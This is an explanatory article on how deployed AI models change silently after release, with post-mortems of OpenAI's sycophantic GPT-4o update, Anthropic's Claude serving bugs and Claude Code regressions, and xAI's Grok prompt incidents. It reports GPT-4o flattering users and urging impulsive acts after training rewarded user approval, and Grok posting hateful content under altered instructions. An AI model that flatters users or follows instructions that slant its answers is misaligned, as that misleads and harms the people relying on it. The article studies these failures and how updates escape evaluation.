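# Silent updates and continual learning in deployed AI models

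## How a model changes after release

A large language model is a program that generates text by predicting it one piece at a time. Most people use one through a service such as ChatGPT, which OpenAI runs on computers it controls. Because users never hold a copy of the model, the company can change it at any time, and everyone gets the new version without installing anything. Sometimes the company announces the change and gives the model a new name, but often it keeps the old name. A silent update is a change that alters how a deployed system behaves without users being told.

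On August 6, 2026, OpenAI changed the model GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT but kept its name. In *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), the company promised more direct answers with tighter formatting and less unneeded detail, so a subscriber who asked the same question before and after the update would probably get a shorter reply the second time. The samples OpenAI published compare the updated Sol with an older model, GPT-5.5 Instant, not with the previous version of Sol. The update applied only to the Chat part of ChatGPT. Work and Codex, the parts for longer tasks and programming, kept the previous version, so from that day the name GPT-5.6 Sol referred to two versions.

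### The layers between a question and an answer

In the narrow sense, a model is its weights, the billions of numbers set during training that determine how likely each next piece of text is. The serving stack is everything between the weights and the user. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026), a study of how providers report changes, counts an undisclosed change to a safety filter or a routing rule as a silent update even if the weights stay the same. This seems right, since users only ever interact with the whole system.

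New weights can change anything a model does. In October 2025, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company retrained GPT-5 Instant to recognise signs of emotional distress and respond to them better, again without a new name. Training aimed at one habit can also affect others. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, point out that fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples, typically shifts all the weights, and that fine-tuning in one subject can affect answers in another. In June 2025 OpenAI released a version of its o4-mini model meant to improve the length of responses. Within a week its monitoring tools detected a rise in flagged content, and the company began a rollback to the earlier version. It had done the same in April after a GPT-4o update made the model overly agreeable.

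A provider can also change a model's weights without further training. Quantization stores each weight less precisely, which saves memory and money but can make the model somewhat less accurate. Abraham and Bucknall found that Together AI and Groq both hosted the open model gpt-oss-120b, but only Together AI stated the precision it used.

The system prompt is text that the provider places before the user's own, usually hidden from the user. The provider can edit it without retraining the model. OpenAI edited system prompts in May 2025 to make GPT-4o call its image generator when people wanted a picture, and in January 2026 to make GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational. An edit can also affect behavior it was not meant to change. In April 2026, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, added an instruction to be less wordy and found that, together with other prompt changes, it hurt the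 quality of code.

Reasoning models work through a problem in text before they answer, and a setting controls how long they spend on it. Lowering that setting generally makes answers faster but shallower, even though the weights stay the same. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI lowered two of the thinking-time settings for GPT-5.2 Thinking, saying that users preferred faster responses. The same update also lowered the "Extended" setting by accident. OpenAI restored it on February 4, so people who had chosen longer thinking got less of it for more than three weeks.

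Routing decides which model receives a request. With GPT-5, ChatGPT began switching between models automatically, and the rules for switching can change. OpenAI first sent conversations that showed acute distress to its slower reasoning models, then in October 2025 began sending many of these conversations to the retrained GPT-5 Instant. Usage limits can also change which model responds. From March 2026, ChatGPT switched paying users who reached their limit on GPT-5.4 Thinking to the smaller GPT-5.4 mini.

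Filters are programs, separate from the model, that read the request or the answer and can block either. Abraham and Bucknall note that Microsoft's Azure cloud by default applies content filters to GPT-5 that OpenAI's own API does not have. (An API, or application programming interface, is the channel through which other companies' software calls a model.) A request answered through one channel may therefore be blocked in the other. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, a monitor also checks some of GPT-6 Astra's work in the background and can stop a conversation partway through for review.

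The inference software can also change. This is the code that turns a request into numbers, runs the weights on them and turns the result back into text. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on September 22, 2026. Three days later it fixed a bug in image encoding that had degraded both models' understanding of pictures, and it advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. The post *OpenAI Responses API changes models’ behavior* describes a subtler case, in which fine-tuned models answered certain prompts differently depending on which of two OpenAI interfaces carried the request, and the difference appeared every time. The post's guess is that the newer interface encodes prompts differently, but only OpenAI could confirm it.

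Hardware has the smallest effect and causes a good deal of confusion, because it adds to randomness that exists anyway. At each step the model gives every candidate token *i* (a word or part of one) a score *z*, and the software draws the next token with probability

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where *T*, the temperature, sets how adventurous the draw is. Near zero the top-scoring token almost always wins. At higher values two identical requests readily get different answers. The scores wobble too. Servers process requests in batches, the other requests in a batch slightly affect the arithmetic, and the next request may go to a different processor. Chauvin and colleagues sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" over two weeks and saw the probabilities fluctuate around an average. One odd answer, then, is very weak evidence of an update. A lasting shift in the average is much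 better evidence, though a new set of processors could produce that as well as new weights could.

### Names that move and names that stay

Developers who call a model through an API can usually choose between two kinds of name. A snapshot name, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, refers to a fixed version. An alias is a name that the provider can point at a newer version. OpenAI's alias chat-latest follows the model in ChatGPT, and the company updated the model behind it three times between August and November 2026. Google offers "latest" names for its Gemini models and promises two weeks' notice by email before it changes the version behind one. Abraham and Bucknall counted ten documented releases in nineteen months under deepseek-chat, a name used by the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

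A model's name doesn't reliably show whether it is an alias or a fixed snapshot. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that version, while claude-sonnet-4-6, which has the same format, is a snapshot whose weights never change.

Even a snapshot fixes at most the weights. Anthropic tells customers that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around a fixed model can change, and that such an infrastructure update is the most likely cause when a stable model starts behaving unexpectedly. Customers also have to trust that the weights haven't changed. The provider itself supplies the model name in an API response, and Abraham and Bucknall found no public way to check that the weights, system prompt and filters behind that name match those in a published safety evaluation.

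People who use the chat window have less assurance of a fixed model. When OpenAI brought GPT-6 to ChatGPT's Chat tab in October 2026, its *ChatGPT release notes* listed GPT-6 Sol as the standard model for the Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise plans, and GPT-6 Luna for the free plan and the paid Go plan.

### Frozen models and models that learn in use

*When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) lists four steps in the usual life of a model: train, freeze, evaluate and deploy. During training, a company can save checkpoints, each a complete copy of the weights at one moment. To freeze the model, the company stops training and chooses one checkpoint, which gives testers a fixed object to examine. If the company then deploys that same checkpoint, the test results apply to the weights that people use, at least until the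 next update.

Users influence a frozen model with a delay, because the model learns nothing while people are talking to it. A company collects their feedback, trains a new version on it, tests that version and releases it. OpenAI said that its March 2026 update to GPT-5.3 Instant directly reflected user feedback.

In continual learning, a company trains, evaluates and deploys a model, then keeps updating its weights from new experience while it is in use. The Oxford piece describes a hypothetical coding assistant called CodeBot. Programmers accept some of its suggestions, reject others and correct a few, and each reaction adjusts the weights. If those reactions supply the reward signal, a number that rates each response during training, the method is online reinforcement learning. After six months, CodeBot's weights differ from those the evaluators tested, possibly without anyone having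 decided on any particular change in its behaviour. If users who object to a refusal usually turn out to have a legitimate reason, a model that learns from their satisfaction will gradually refuse less, and the results of its original refusal test will no longer describe its behaviour.

Continual learning is attractive because a frozen CodeBot trained in January has no information about a programming library released in March, and it repeats a mistake however often its users correct it. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative piece from January 2026, continual learning at scale had not yet reached frontier models, the most capable general ones. It already exists in narrower products, such as the coding tool Cursor, which ships new checkpoints within hours.

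These changes are different from memory. When ChatGPT recalls a user's name, the software has stored a note and added it to the text that the model processes before answering. Document retrieval similarly finds a relevant file and adds passages from it. Neither method changes the model's weights, and a bad entry is easy to correct. ChatGPT users can see some of the saved memories and past chats behind a personalised response and delete or edit what is out of date, according to Neowin's *OpenAI upgrades ChatGPT's default Instant model with better accuracy and personalization*. Information learned by changing the weights has no entry to delete, and nobody yet knows how to remove it reliably. Memory is another possible innocent explanation for the cyclist's two answers, since a note that ChatGPT saved during the week could have changed the second reply on its own.

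### Versions between releases

A user may therefore be using a version that belongs to no announced release, called an intermediate model state. Users encounter these states in three common ways.

A user may be part of an A/B test, in which the company randomly gives some people the old version and others a candidate for the new one, then compares the results. The candidate may never be released. Companies say little about individual tests. The most OpenAI discloses about them in its release notes is that it bases changes to default thinking time on "ongoing experiments".

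A company may have decided on an update but not yet delivered it to everyone. Unlike a candidate in a test, such an update is one the company already expects all users to receive. In a staged rollout, the company starts with a small share of users and widens the release if the measurements look good. Companies also phase releases by subscription. GPT-6 began reaching ChatGPT's Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise users on October 7, 2026, and users on the free and Go plans the following day, so for a while two people discussing ChatGPT could have been using different models.

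With continual learning, a user interacts with one checkpoint in an ongoing series. Unlike a test candidate or a partial rollout, that checkpoint need not lead to a finished version. The checkpoint someone used in the morning may be gone by evening, and no one can go back and test it unless the company saved it.

### Four questions inside one complaint

People who believe a model has changed often say it got worse, which can mean four different things. Users of Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code complained for six weeks in 2026 that its quality had declined. They were right, but the model's weights had not changed, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026).

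Whether anything changed at all is a question of measurement. *RADE* (2026), a framework for running language models safely, offers a simple statistic for it:

$$D = \frac{\text{requests whose type of outcome differs between the two versions}}{\text{all requests in the test set}}$$

Here *D* compares consecutive versions of a system, before and after an update, by the type of outcome for each request, such as answering, declining or passing it to a person. If an update turns 20 refusals out of 1,000 requests into answers and changes nothing else, *D* is 0.02, whether or not those refusals were necessary. If the update makes every medical answer wrong but the system still answers the same requests, *D* is zero. The statistic measures one kind of drift, which is change in behaviour over time, for better or worse, and it can be used to find requests that someone should inspect.

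A regression is something a system did well before an update and does worse after it. Judging that a system got worse requires a standard as well as a measurement, because people can disagree about which things count. For example, the shorter thinking times of January 2026 suited users who wanted speed but were a loss for someone checking a proof.

Developers disclose some updates more fully than others. OpenAI announced the August change to GPT-5.6 Sol on the day, so that update was not silent, even if some users never read the announcement. It described the accidental cut in thinking time in an entry dated February 4, the day of the repair. Other notices give little detail about what changed. OpenAI said its February 2026 update to GPT-5.2 Instant improved "response style and quality", and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "Not a huge change", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI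 says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality* (2026).

The other three answers do not establish whether a system is safe. A system that never changes can be unsafe from its first day, and a popular, fully announced update may still have weakened a safeguard. To determine whether a system is safe, evaluators need to test the version people are using, with its prompts, filters and routing in place. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* reports four small probes of deployed systems, one repeated over 30 days, in which behaviour varied with the language of the request, the service that hosted the model and the date. Because no provider publicly tied its running system to one evaluated version, the probes could not show which layer caused the variation or whether the published safety results still applied.

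## Company accounts of updates that went wrong

A company's engineers can find out which layer of a system changed. After a serious enough failure, the company sometimes publishes a post-mortem explaining what went wrong, why its checks missed the problem and how it fixed it. OpenAI and Anthropic published detailed post-mortems between spring 2025 and spring 2026. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, gave shorter explanations for three 2025 incidents involving its chatbot Grok.

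### GPT-4o, April 2025

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, a behaviour researchers call sycophancy. When one user asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". The example comes from *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. The longer of OpenAI's two accounts, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts.

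The cause lay in training. To make an update of this kind, OpenAI takes a base model, trains it on examples of ideal responses and then applies reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, several reward signals rate them, and the training software adjusts the weights so that highly rated responses become more likely. One signal might rate whether an answer is correct, another whether it is safe, another whether users like it. In simplified form, the total reward for a response *y* is

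$$R(y) = \sum_k w_k \, r_k(y)$$

where *r* is the rating from signal *k* and *w* is the weight that OpenAI gives that signal. The April update added a signal built from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and the other changes in the update together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

OpenAI has not published the weights it gave each signal, but a hypothetical example shows how changing them could favor flattery. In this example, a candid answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on the thumbs signal, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If the primary signal has a weight of 0.8 and the thumbs signal 0.2, the candid answer wins by 0.74 to 0.58. If the two signals have equal weight, the flattering answer wins by 0.70 to 0.65, even if nobody at the company wanted flattery.

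The update also included changes to memory and fresher data. OpenAI thought each change might have contributed, although each had looked beneficial when engineers tested it alone. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. In a shorter account from the same week, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries heard much the same, that the training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. The accounts agree, but they all rely on people at OpenAI.

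OpenAI said its engineers first ran offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and chat. Experienced model designers then talked to the candidate model, in what the company informally calls "vibe checks", to catch problems that automated tests might miss. Safety evaluations came next. The ones that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by a malicious user, and OpenAI also tested answers to questions about subjects like suicide and health. It tested for hallucination and deception too, but used those results more to track overall progress than to stop a release. For its most capable models, it added red teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses, and checks for catastrophic risks, such as help with bioweapons. The last step was an A/B test with a small number of users, in which the company compared thumbs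 ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use.

The flattering version passed nearly all of these checks. The offline results generally looked good, and the people in the A/B test seemed to like the model. No test in the launch process measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time and its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, discouraged it. Anthropic had built a sycophancy test in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Only OpenAI's hands-on testers had doubts, and some of them could say only that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the test results and released the update.

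The A/B test was poorly suited to detecting this fault because it measured whether users liked the responses, and the model had learned to produce responses users liked. The company had used thumbs data to help train the model and then used it to help evaluate the model.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a more detailed account, which appears to conflict with OpenAI's on one point. Engineers had narrowed many candidates to a handful, and a version known internally as HH did best in the A/B test. Users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to prolong the conversation and to validate the user. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees told the reporters that the team had created a Slack channel to discuss it. Both could be true if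 the discussion never reached the formal review, but the warning these employees remember was more specific than the one OpenAI described.

The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. That day Sam Altman wrote on X that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality", but OpenAI made no fuller announcement because it expected the change to be subtle. Complaints began right away. Staff watched early usage over the weekend, and by Sunday, April 27, they could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night they edited the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday they began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable. HH had been in use for about five days.

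OpenAI described the restored model as an earlier version with more balanced responses. It was probably more balanced than HH, but it was still somewhat sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company went back to GG, a version from late March. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI did not go back further because an older version would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT; nine went to hospital and three died. They describe harm that continued through the spring and summer, and HH was in use for only a few days of that period.

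The company promised to change its review so that problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality could block a launch, even if the only evidence was a tester's impression and the A/B test looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to the launch process, give hands-on testing more weight, and sometimes let volunteers try an "alpha" version first. It said it would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. Some of its notices from 2026 are terse and seem to fall short of that standard.

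### Claude, August and September 2025

Anthropic's problems that summer came from its serving stack. The company runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Each needs its own software adjustments, and Anthropic says its standard is the same quality for users on all three. Within a few weeks, three separate faults caused Claude to fall short of that standard.

The routing error came first. On August 5, some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 began going to the wrong servers, according to Anthropic's account of the episode, *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025). Engineers had set up those servers for an upcoming context window of one million tokens (the context window is the amount of text a model can take in at once). The error affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On August 29, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads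 work across servers, sent many more requests to the wrong servers. The share reached 16% in the worst hour of August 31.

These percentages don't show how unevenly the problem affected users. The routing was "sticky", so once a request had gone to the wrong server, the follow-up messages probably went there too. Suppose 1,000 people send ten messages each and 0.8% of the messages, or 80, are misrouted. If the errors fell at random, about 77 people would be affected, nearly all of them once. If the routing were perfectly sticky, eight people would have all ten of their messages misrouted and the other 992 would have none. The real pattern was somewhere in between, and about 30% of Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message. The error rate also depended on how customers accessed Claude. It peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.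 This unevenness helps explain why some customers were certain that Claude had got worse while others were puzzled by the complaints.

The corrupted output began on August 25, when Anthropic deployed a faulty configuration to the TPU servers. An optimization meant to speed up generation occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so an English answer might contain a Thai or Chinese character, or code might contain an obvious syntax error. The problem affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until August 28, and Sonnet 4 until September 2, when Anthropic rolled the change back.

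The compiler fault was harder to understand. A compiler translates a program into instructions for a particular chip. Before Claude's software draws the next token, it picks out the most probable candidates. On TPUs, Anthropic used an approximate method for this because it was faster. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the most probable token sometimes disappeared at a temperature of zero. Different parts of the calculation used different levels of numerical precision, so they could rank different tokens highest. The engineers added a workaround. In late August 2025, they rewrote the code and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the underlying cause.

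An earlier workaround had been hiding a deeper bug in how Anthropic's software chose the next word. With certain batch sizes and model configurations, the approximate method it used to find the most likely words returned completely wrong results and could drop the best candidates. If a model gives the right word a probability of 95% and the software drops that word, the model has to choose from words that share the other 5%. The bug was also intermittent. A prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and switching on debugging tools could change the result. Anthropic confirmed the fault in Haiku 3.5 and rolled back the change there on September 4, then on Opus 3 on September 12. Its engineers could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 but rolled back the change there too as a precaution. They then replaced the approximate method with an exact one, which is slightly less efficient.

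McAllister gives several reasons why this took weeks. Anthropic's benchmarks and safety evaluations did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not sent in as feedback, which were often the ones they needed. The faults also caused different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints seemed contradictory. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with that day's change to load balancing.

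Some engineers blamed the tests. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a comment on the forum Hacker News by Mike Hearn, who criticized an apparent lack of unit tests, which are small automatic checks of individual pieces of code. Anthropic mainly planned to run more sensitive evaluations of the model, and to run them continuously on the live service. Hearn's criticism applies best to the compiler fault. A check that compared the approximate list of tokens with the exact one might have found that fault if it ran under the right conditions, but it would not have helped with the routing error.

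Users noticed the drop in Claude's quality before Anthropic did. By late August, developers were sharing examples on Reddit, X and YouTube, and some suspected that Anthropic was throttling its service or had quietly changed the model, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*. Anthropic opened an incident in the first week of September, about four weeks after the routing error began.

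Anthropic added to its explanation over the next two weeks. On September 9, it reported two bugs on its public status page (*Model output quality*, 2025). It said both were resolved and that the routing error had affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. On September 12, it added Opus 3 to the list of affected models. In its September 17 post-mortem, it reported three bugs and said the routing error had affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests at its peak. The routing fix had still not reached every platform.

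### Claude Code, March and April 2026

Anthropic published its next post-mortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, on April 23, 2026. It covers three changes to the software around the model. These changes did not affect customers who called the models directly through the API.

On March 4 Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium. At high effort the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. Medium effort gave slightly less intelligent results and much shorter waits on most tasks in the company's own tests. Anthropic explained the change in a dialog box inside the product, so the update was not silent. The company later called this the wrong trade-off. Users soon complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the effort setting easier to see and change, but most people stayed on medium, and on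 April 7 it restored the higher default.

The second change was an efficiency measure that contained a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation history, so the model has a record of why it made its previous edits. Anthropic's servers also cache the history, storing a processed copy that they can reuse. After a long enough break the copy is gone, and the next request costs more. In an extreme case described by Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, someone returning to a 900,000-token session could use up a large part of their usage allowance with one message. So on March 26 engineers shipped code that was meant to delete the older reasoning once, when a session had been idle for more than an hour, and then carry on as usual.

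Instead, the code deleted Claude's earlier reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session. A programmer returning to a half-finished job after a break would find that Claude still had the files and edits but only the latest piece of the reasoning behind them. Users reported forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. The repeated deletions also stopped the cache from working, and Anthropic believes this is why some people used up their limits faster than they expected.

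The bug got past human reviewers, automated code review, several kinds of automated test and everyday use by Anthropic's staff. It appeared only in sessions that had gone idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One of them, a change to how the program displayed reasoning, suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Engineers took more than a week to find the cause and fixed it on April 10. When they later had two models review the faulty code, Opus 4.7 found the bug once it had the surrounding code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

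The last change was the instruction to be less wordy. Opus 4.7 tends to write a lot, so Anthropic added length limits to the system prompt when it released the model on April 16. The limits were 25 words between tool calls (when the model runs a command or opens a file) and 100 words in a final response, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no regression. While investigating the complaints, engineers ran a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each (ablation). One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the limits on April 20.

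Anthropic did not name that evaluation or give its size, which makes the 3% hard to judge. If a test has 500 tasks and a model passes about 70% of them, chance alone can easily move the score by three points between two runs. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, reports that Dave Kennedy, who runs the security firm TrustedSec, told Forbes that the firm had measured a 47% fall in Claude's code quality. The two figures are not really comparable, because Kennedy's team tracked defects, security problems and completed tasks over the whole episode, while Anthropic's 3% covers only one of the three changes.

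Users were angry about Anthropic's earlier explanations as well as the faults. Nolan reports that Anthropic at first implied nothing was wrong and users were largely to blame. It then attributed the problems to changes it had made to reduce waiting and token use, and said its public changelog had listed those changes. It gave its account of three missteps only after that. Anthropic has said it began investigating in early March and could not at first tell the complaints from normal variation in feedback.

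The post-mortem may also omit an earlier cause. On April 2 Stella Laurenzo, a director at the chipmaker AMD, filed a complaint that blamed "the Feb updates", as *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse* (2026) recounts. Laurenzo had analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls, and found that Claude had gone from researching a problem first to editing first. InfoQ judged that these symptoms closely matched Anthropic's three causes. But the earliest of the three dates from March 4, so none can explain a decline in February.

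One possible cause is adaptive thinking, which lets the model adjust how much it reasons about each task. Cherny said in April that it arrived with Opus 4.6 in early February, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic did not mention it in its post-mortem. The company may have checked it and found it harmless, or the work in Laurenzo's logs may have become harder.

Anthropic promised that more of its staff would use the same version of Claude Code as the public, that it would run a broad set of evaluations for every change to the system prompt, and that it would release riskier changes gradually. The company had already promised more sensitive evaluations in September 2025, but in March 2026 its evaluations again failed at first to reproduce what users were reporting. However, the earlier promise followed faults in the inference software, while the 2026 faults were in a product built on top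 of it.

### Grok, February to July 2025

Grok answers people publicly on X, so its failures are unusually easy to see. In February 2025, users found a new line in its system prompt telling it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". VentureBeat reported that a user known as Wyatt Walls had posted screenshots of it. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied that an employee who had come from OpenAI had made the change without asking anyone (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*) and, according to eWeek, that code reviewers had missed it. xAI removed the line as soon as people pointed it out. Babuschkin took this as evidence that the system worked, and in one respect it did, because xAI let users read the prompt and they could therefore find the line.

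On May 14 Grok began telling people about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's statistics and another about a picture of a dog. New York Times reporter Aric Toler was the first to document the pattern, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). In a statement quoted by Gizmodo, xAI said the problem began at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, when someone made "an unauthorized modification" to the prompt, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The behaviour lasted a few hours, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025).

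Whoever made the edit bypassed xAI's review process. The company promised to add checks so that employees could not change the prompt without review, set up a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock, and publish its system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

Less than two months later, Grok was praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". In its first statement, on July 9, xAI said that it had acted to block hate speech before Grok posted and could update the model "where training could be improved" (CBS News). Musk wrote the same day that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". Late on July 11, xAI gave a more technical explanation, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). It said that an update at about 11 p.m.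 Pacific time on July 7 had changed code that ran before the model, which added old, discarded instructions to Grok's input.

xAI's engineers saw the replies the next morning and ran ablations to find which instructions were responsible. They identified three. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and keep things engaging. In a hateful thread these instructions led Grok to join in. The update had been live for 16 hours when xAI switched Grok's replies off. The company then deleted the old code and promised to publish the new prompt.

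A competing explanation is that xAI edited Grok's published prompt over the July 4 weekend, telling it not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Czopek (2025) pointed out this edit in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* before xAI gave its technical account. The line closely resembles one of the three that xAI blamed, and either or both could have contributed. The replacement prompt still encouraged politically incorrect claims backed by good evidence, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*.

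If xAI's account is right, the promise from May also had a gap. The harmful instructions came from code outside the prompt published on GitHub, so anyone who checked that prompt would have missed them.

### The cases compared

The table counts time from the day each change first reached users.

| Change | Layer changed | Time to detection | Who noticed first | Time to reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
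| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Weights | 3 days | Testers had vague doubts before launch, then users complained | 3 days to the prompt patch, about 5 to full rollback |
| Claude routing error, August 2025 | Routing | About 4 weeks | Users | 30 days to the fix, 44 until it reached every platform |
| Claude corrupted output, August 2025 | Inference software on TPUs | Up to 8 days | Users | 8 days |
| Claude compiler fault, August 2025 | Inference software on TPUs | Up to 10 days for Haiku 3.5 | Users | About 10 days for Haiku 3.5, 18 for Opus 3 |
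| Claude Code effort, March 2026 (announced) | Default setting | Soon after release | Users | 34 days |
| Claude Code lost reasoning, March 2026 | Product software | More than a week to find the cause | Users | 15 days |
| Claude Code length limits, April 2026 | System prompt | Up to 4 days | Anthropic, while investigating complaints | 4 days |
| Grok, February 2025 | System prompt | Unknown | A user on X | Immediate once users pointed it out |
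| Grok, May 2025 | System prompt | Hours | Users and a reporter | Hours |
| Grok, July 2025 | Code that adds instructions | Overnight | Unclear: xAI cited both its staff and X users | 16 hours |

Companies detected changes fastest when they affected everyone in the same obvious way. Anyone on X could see Grok bring up South Africa in reply to unrelated posts, such as a picture of a dog. The routing error lasted a month because it affected a small share of requests and most customers never encountered it. Anthropic knew exactly what it had changed when it lowered the effort setting, but that change lasted slightly longer because the company needed time to accept that users disliked it.

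The speed of a repair also depends on the layer being changed. A company can edit a prompt in minutes, but OpenAI took a full day to replace a model for hundreds of millions of people, even though the older version was ready. In the meantime, it patched the prompt to limit the damage.

### The limits of post-mortems

These accounts are good evidence that such failures happen and can get past a serious review. A company has little reason to invent an embarrassing bug, and competitors treated at least one account as credible. Clive Chan, an engineer at OpenAI, publicly congratulated the people at Anthropic who found and wrote up the faults of August 2025.

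These accounts give little evidence of how often updates go wrong, because companies choose which failures to write about. They have the strongest reason to publish when customers already know that something has happened, which may be why users were the first to notice the fault in so many of the table's cases. In June 2025, by contrast, OpenAI's own monitoring caught the fault in o4-mini within a week. Companies would probably never publish a post-mortem of a change that made answers slightly worse for everyone but drew no complaints.

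A company also writes its own explanation, and admitting a bug is less damaging than admitting a decision to save money. Many Claude Code users suspected that Anthropic was short of computing power and was rationing it. The company said that it never intentionally degrades its models, and the three causes it gave are consistent with that. But in the summary of its post-mortem, Anthropic wrote that it deleted old reasoning to shorten waits, and in the detailed section that it did so to lower costs for users. A commenter on Hacker News thought the real aim was to cut Anthropic's own costs. Anthropic told Nolan that demand had stretched its infrastructure and that the faults had specific technical causes. Both statements can be true, but they don't establish why Anthropic chose to delete old reasoning.

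Outsiders can rarely check what caused a bad update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries partly managed to do so for GPT-4o by talking to employees, and their reporting made the name HH and the Slack channel public. Grok allowed a more direct test, because xAI had published its prompts. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports that the newspaper put 41 political questions to Grok through the API under several of its old prompts. The Times found that by July 11 the changes had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions. The experiment confirmed that a few lines of instructions can shift Grok's answers a long way, but it could not show who had added a line in May or whether discarded code had caused the problem in July.

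Published prompts also don't account for everything Grok does. In April 2025, two months after xAI removed the instruction that protected Musk and Trump, Grok still did not repeat its earlier criticism of them. xAI said the prompt had not changed, and The Decoder suspected further training or some other control outside it. Babuschkin answered "Good point" when someone asked xAI to be more open about such controls.

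## Repeated tests of the same model name

Outsiders can look for changes without a company's help by asking a model the same questions on different dates and comparing the answers. The method is cheap and needs only ordinary access. But answers can differ even if the model hasn't been updated. They vary by chance, a chatbot may have found something new on the web, a router may have sent the second request elsewhere, or the testers may have changed the test without noticing.

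### The fall in GPT-4's scores

In the best-known test of this kind, reported in *How Is ChatGPT’s Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. One task was to identify whether numbers were prime (divisible only by 1 and themselves) or composite, using 500 of each and a prompt that told the model to think step by step. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, about what random guessing would score, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

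GPT-4's average answer also shrank from 638 characters in March to about four in June, because by then the model usually wrote only yes or no without showing its working. That month it called nearly 99% of the numbers composite, which was right about half the time.

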